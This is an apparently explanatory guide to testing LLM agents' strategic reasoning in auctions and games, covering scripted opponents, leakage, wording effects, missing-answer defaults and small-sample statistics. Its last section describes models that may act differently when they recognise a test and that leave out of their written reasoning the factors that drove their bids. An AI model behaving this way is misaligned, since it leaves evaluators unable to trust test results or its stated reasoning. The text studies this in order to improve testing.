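An agent that bids at the last moment may have worked out that waiting helps, or it may bid late in every auction. The bids look the same either way, so a tester can't tell which is true by watching one kind of auction. The tester has to change something that affects whether waiting helps, then check whether the agent's timing changes too.

### A test with two opponents

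Suppose the agent is bidding on a coin it values at 100 in an eBay-style auction with a hard close, a minimum bid of 10 and an increment of 1. Early bids always arrive, but late bids have an 80 percent chance of arriving. The tester writes two programs for the agent to bid against, copied from the opponents that Ockenfels and Roth used to prove that an eBay bidder has no dominant strategy. One opens with 10 and bids 150 as soon as anyone outbids it, and the other never bids.

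Against the program that retaliates, an early bid of 100 loses the coin and earns nothing. A last-moment bid has a 0.8 chance of arriving and wins the coin for 11 if it does, so waiting has an expected gain of 0.8 × (100 − 11), or 71.2. Against the program that never bids, an early bid wins the coin for 10 and gains 90, while waiting has an expected gain of 0.8 × 90, or 72.

The agent's loss is the expected gain from the best response minus the expected gain from what the agent did.

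| Agent | Loss against the program that retaliates | Loss against the program that never bids |
|---|---|---|
| Always bids early | 71.2 | 0 |
| Always bids late | 0 | 18 |
| Adapts to the opponent | 0 | 0 |

The tester should report the two losses separately, because their average depends on how often each opponent appears. If the opponents appear equally often, the agent that always bids late has an average loss of 9 and looks like a fairly good strategist. If fewer than about one opponent in five retaliates, the agent that always bids early has the lower average loss.

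The score uses expected gains so that it doesn't count bad luck as a mistake. An agent that is right to wait will still lose the coin one time in five because its bid doesn't arrive.

The agent also needs a way to tell the opponents apart, which here is the opening bid of 10. If both programs opened with 10, no agent could be sure of avoiding a loss in a single auction. The tester would then have to describe the opponent's strategy in the instructions or let the agent play the same opponent repeatedly. The first option tests whether the agent can work out a best response, and the second also tests whether it can learn.

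### Changing one feature at a time

A more useful opponent for testing the rules opens with 10 and, whenever the agent outbids it, raises its bid in small steps up to a limit of 60. An agent that bids 100 early wins for 61 and gains 39. Waiting still has an expected gain of 71.2, so the agent should wait. Each change in the table makes bidding early the best response.

| Change | Gain from bidding early | Expected gain from waiting |
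|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 71.2 |
| Soft close instead of hard close | 39 | 31.2 |
| Nobody sees any bids until the close | 89 | 71.2 |
| 30% of late bids arrive instead of 80% | 39 | 26.7 |
| Opponent never bids | 90 | 72 |

Under the soft close, the opponent still has time to go up to 60 after a late bid arrives, so waiting only adds the risk that the bid gets lost. When bids are invisible, the opponent doesn't know it has fallen behind, so an early bid is safe. If only the reliability of late bids changes, waiting is better as long as more than about 44 percent (39/89) of them arrive.

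Testing whether the agent accounts for its freedom to withdraw requires a different opponent, because the one in the table responds to an early bid the same way whether or not the agent can withdraw it. Suppose the new opponent opens with 10 and gives up if it sees a binding bid, but otherwise keeps raising to 60. If bids are binding, bidding early gains 89, which is more than waiting gains. If the agent can withdraw, an early bid doesn't deter the opponent and gains only 39, so the agent should wait.

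An agent that always waits gets the first row of the table right and the other four wrong, while one that reasons about timing should switch in all four. But an agent might also switch for a poor reason, such as becoming cautious whenever its instructions contain an extra rule. The tester also needs changes that should make no difference, such as a new rule about delivery or a rise from 80 to 90 percent in the share of late bids that arrive. If the agent starts bidding early after one of these, its other switches are weaker evidence of reasoning.

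The auction experiment by Ariely and colleagues is a good model for this design because it varied the closing rule and the reliability of late bids separately. It also used rounds, so slow typing could not make someone a late bidder.

A tester must also decide what counts as bidding late. Shah and colleagues used the day of the winner's last raise, which can't distinguish a bidder who waited from one who raised steadily. Ariely and colleagues measured how far each bid exceeded the minimum allowed. Under a hard close where every late bid arrived, late bids exceeded the minimum by about four times as much as early ones. Under a soft close, they exceeded it by only half as much. Bidders already in the lead rarely bid early, but under a hard close they bid late almost as often as those who were behind. A leader who raises is not reacting to a rival's last move, so these late bids were probably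 planned.

### Checking whether a fixed habit predicts the choices

Another way to test for a habit is to check how well it predicts the agent's next action. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) did this with a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Two players each receive a secret number from 1 to 6, announce a number at least as high, and choose how high an announcement they will challenge. In the paper's computed equilibrium, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and the others never do. Among players with a 3 or less, the bluffing rate is therefore two-thirds.

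The models bluffed with those low numbers 11 to 73 percent of the time. A rule that gave each model a single bluffing rate predicted its choices in new games at least as well as the equilibrium did, with or without an allowance for mistakes. Where the data allowed a test, no model bluffed with the particular numbers that the equilibrium prescribes. A model can therefore bluff about as often as the equilibrium prescribes but with the wrong numbers.

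An agent that bids late in half of its auctions, when waiting is right in half of them, may still not be responding to incentives. To check, a tester can compare two rules for predicting when the agent bids. The first assumes the same chance of a late bid in every auction, and the second assumes the agent makes the best response in each one. If the second rule predicts the agent's timing in new auctions no better than the first, there is little sign that the agent is responding to incentives.

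### Measuring what the agent's moves reveal

An agent can have good timing and still tell its rivals too much. One way to measure this is to have an observer guess the agent's private value before and after seeing its moves:

leakage = 1 − (average error after seeing the moves)/(average error before).

If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the observer's best guess at the start is 50, which is wrong by 25 on average. If seeing the moves reduces the average error to 10, the error has fallen by 60 percent, so the leakage score is 60 percent (1 − 10/25). Moves that reveal only whether the value is above or below 50 have a score of 50 percent, because the observer can then guess 75 or 25 and be wrong by 12.5 on average. A negative score means that seeing the moves made the observer's guesses worse.

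A low score may mean only that the observer was bad at guessing, so the observer should be the best prediction program available, trained on the agent's past moves and tested on new ones. The tester can first give the program only the agent's offers, then its offers and messages together. The difference between the two scores shows how much the messages reveal beyond the offers.

For decisions about timing, the observer should see only what rivals could see while they still had time to respond. A sniper that bids its full value in the last second may leak nothing by this measure, even if everyone can work out the value afterwards. Leakage after the auction closes also matters if the agent will meet the same rivals again.

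Zero leakage is not always the right target, because an agent may have to reveal something to get what it wants. In the disclosure experiments, a buyer who wanted 80 units had to ask for them. An agent can avoid all leakage by never bidding, but then it never wins. The tester should therefore look at leakage and loss together, and compare the agent's leakage with that of an agent playing the best response.

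### Comparing moving first with moving second

An agent's first-mover score is its average performance when it moves first minus its average when it moves second. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this score for 12 models in three strategy games. For most models, the two win rates differed by no more than about 5 percentage points. Gemini 2 Flash won 13.2 points more often when it moved first, while GPT-4o won 21.7 points less often and Qwen-Max 16.7 points less often. Each model played about 360 rounds. If it moved first in half of them, a difference of up to about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

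The score mixes the agent's skill with the advantage that the game gives to each position. In the first section's market where firms choose quantities, a perfect player earns 18 as leader and 9 as follower, for a score of +9. In the market where shops set prices, it earns 18 as leader and 25 as follower, for a score of −7. An agent that scores zero in both markets must be playing at least one position badly in each, so its scores don't show that it is balanced. A more useful test compares the agent's result in each position with the best result available there.

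The score also overstates what an agent gains by leading. Two firms that choose quantities at the same time earn 16 each, so leading adds only 2. The other 7 points of the +9 come from the follower's loss. Separating the leader's gain from the follower's loss requires a third version of the game, in which both sides move at once.

The tester decides who moves first, so the score also doesn't measure whether the agent would have chosen to move first. To find out, the tester can let the agent choose when to move. The agent should move early in the quantity market, and wait in the price market if it expects its rival to lead.

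### Agents that fix on one partner

Some agents commit when nothing obliges them to. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners for 50 rounds. In the main version, one partner answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The models did not know these rates but saw each partner's record before every choice. The researchers reminded them in the instructions that a partner with few attempts might deserve more testing, and the models could switch at any time without penalty.

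In 30 runs for each model, all three models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay there, even when both partners were equally good. When one partner was worse, they often settled on that one. GPT-5 tried both partners somewhat more than the other models did, but it often ended up using one almost exclusively.

A few rounds give very little evidence of which partner is better. After three questions each, the better partner is ahead 44 percent of the time, the worse one is ahead 25 percent of the time, and otherwise they tie. A standard method for this problem is to score each partner by its success rate plus a bonus, and choose the one with the highest score. The bonus in round t is √(ln t/n) for a partner with n attempts, so it is larger for partners with fewer attempts. Suppose that by round 10 one partner has answered six of eight questions correctly and the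 other has answered its only question wrong. Their scores are 0.75 + 0.54 = 1.29 and 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent tries the second partner again.

Choi and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B this method, with partners that were right 60 and 40 percent of the time. Without help, the model chose the worse partner in most of the last ten rounds in 50 percent of runs. That fell to 23.3 percent when the model had the formula, and to zero when a program calculated the scores for it. This suggests giving such calculations to an ordinary program, since the model could use the scores but not reliably calculate them.

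The experiment shows that an agent may behave as if it had committed even when it is free to withdraw. It does not show how models treat strategic rivals, because the partners had fixed success rates and gained nothing from being chosen. A tester who allows withdrawal should also check whether the agent ever withdraws, for example by swapping the partners' success rates halfway through and counting the rounds until the agent switches partners.

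### Familiar games and changes in wording

An agent may recall how to play a game instead of working it out. Yuan and colleagues altered the rules of the games they borrowed to prevent this. In one game, about defending a battlefield, the instructions called the defending units soldiers, but several models still wrote about a "peashooter", a unit from the game *Plants vs. Zombies*. The researchers had to change the design again to remove verbal cues.

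For the same reason, a test based on eBay should also run under an invented name. But changing the wording alone can change behaviour. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game to two models as a story about claims and challenges, in academic language, and as a bare list of payoffs. The incentives were the same each time. With a low number, GPT-4o mini bluffed 8 percent of the time after the story, 67 percent after the academic description and 65 percent after the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58 and 59 percent.

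Apart from its style, the story differed from the other two versions because it used the word "bluff" and included an example of bluffing. The other two showed the range of permitted announcements every round, starting from the player's own number, which made the room to bluff more obvious. Either difference might have caused GPT-4o mini's change. A tester who renames an eBay auction should therefore change the name first and the rest of the description separately. If an agent waits under a hard close and bids early under a soft close in every wording, it is unlikely to be relying on a remembered phrase.

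### Opponents that are copies of the agent

An agent may do well against copies of itself mostly because of the copies' weaknesses, as Qwen3-Max did as a buyer in the bargaining experiments. GPT-4o's late bids in the closing-rule experiment may also have suited only auctions against copies of GPT-4o. Yuan and colleagues tested each model against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to reduce the bias from shared training.

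A tester doesn't know exactly how other models will respond, so can't calculate the best response to them. It makes sense to start with simple programs, for which the loss score is exact, and then move on to other models and people. Copies of the agent still belong in the test if it will meet them in use. Without them, a tester would have missed that the commuting agents all avoided the same road.

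### Missing answers that look like good play

Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that some of the best-looking play in their first version came from models that had not answered. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and some reasoning models used up the limit before giving an answer. The program then filled in a move without warning. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner paid its own bid, it filled in half the bidder's value, which is exactly the equilibrium bid for two bidders. Kimi K2 looked almost perfect because the program did this for 88.8 percent of its responses.

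In the bluffing game, the program recorded missing answers as decisions not to bluff. This lowered the overall bluffing rate to about 34 percent, which the researchers had wrongly calculated as the equilibrium, so they reported that the models were converging on it. Models that failed to answer were also easy to beat, which inflated their opponents' ratings. A separate error turned missing data into zeros, so the researchers reported in the first version that the new wordings had eliminated bluffing. The new wordings had actually left one model's bluffing unchanged and made the other bluff about eight times as often.

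Shah and colleagues had a similar problem with the rising-price auctions that GPT-5-mini never completed. An earlier version of their results showed its average error there as 0.00, the same as for perfect play. They now mark those results as missing.

The most dangerous default in a timing test is to record an empty answer as a decision to hold, because an agent that has stopped responding will then appear to be waiting on purpose. The tester should keep the raw answers, record failures separately and report how many there were. Leaving failures out of the results would also be misleading, since an agent that fails to answer before a real auction closes has missed the auction. The tester can calculate the loss twice, once for valid answers only and once with each failure counted as no bid.

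### What thirty auctions can show

In the closing-rule experiment, last-day raises decided 19 of 30 hard-close auctions and 2 of 30 soft-close ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual way to calculate the uncertainty in such results is unreliable for small samples. The usual formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of trials. For 2 out of 30, it gives a range from −2 to 16 percent, although a share can't be negative. For 0 out of 30, it gives a range of zero width, which would mean the tester could be certain that the agent never bids late.

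Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of sets of results with known success rates. Even with 100 trials, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval for 19 out of 30 runs from 45.5 to 78.1 percent. Because that range includes values below 50 percent, the experiment can't establish whether GPT-4o's late raises decide most hard-close auctions. The interval for 2 out of 30 runs from 1.8 to 21.3 percent, and even 0 out of 30 would leave an interval reaching 11 percent. Combining the intervals for 19 and 2 out of 30 puts the difference between the closing rules at roughly 34 to 72 percentage points. Thirty auctions per rule were enough to show that timing changed, but not to measure the change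 precisely.

Detecting smaller effects takes many more trials. A tester needs nearly 400 auctions under each rule to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in late bidding from 50 to 40 percent. The trials must also be independent. Three bidders in one auction react to one another, so they do not count as three separate results. Ariely and colleagues therefore treated each group of six people as a single observation when they compared their auction rules.

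### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may act differently than it would with a customer's money. It might be more honest about its limit, or try out strategies instead of pursuing profit. In their eBay instructions, Shah and colleagues asked GPT-4o before each move for its plans for "what bidding strategies to test next", which was a clue that it was in a test. The phrase appeared under both closing rules, so it can't easily explain the difference in bidding between them, but it may have affected how often the copies bid late overall.

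A tester can remove phrases that suggest a test and run the auction again as an ordinary purchasing task, with a realistic listing, a budget and a message from the customer. If the agent's timing changes while the incentives stay the same, the laboratory result is a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use. Searching the agent's written reasoning for mentions of a test can help, but finding none is only weak evidence that the agent didn't suspect one, because bidding models have often left the factors that changed their bids out of their reasoning.

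The tester can also have the agent buy cheap goods in real auctions, with a random draw deciding whether each has a hard or soft close. Ely and Hossain's DVD experiment used a similar method. The agent then has no artificial test to recognise, but the tester no longer controls the opponents and can't calculate the best response exactly.
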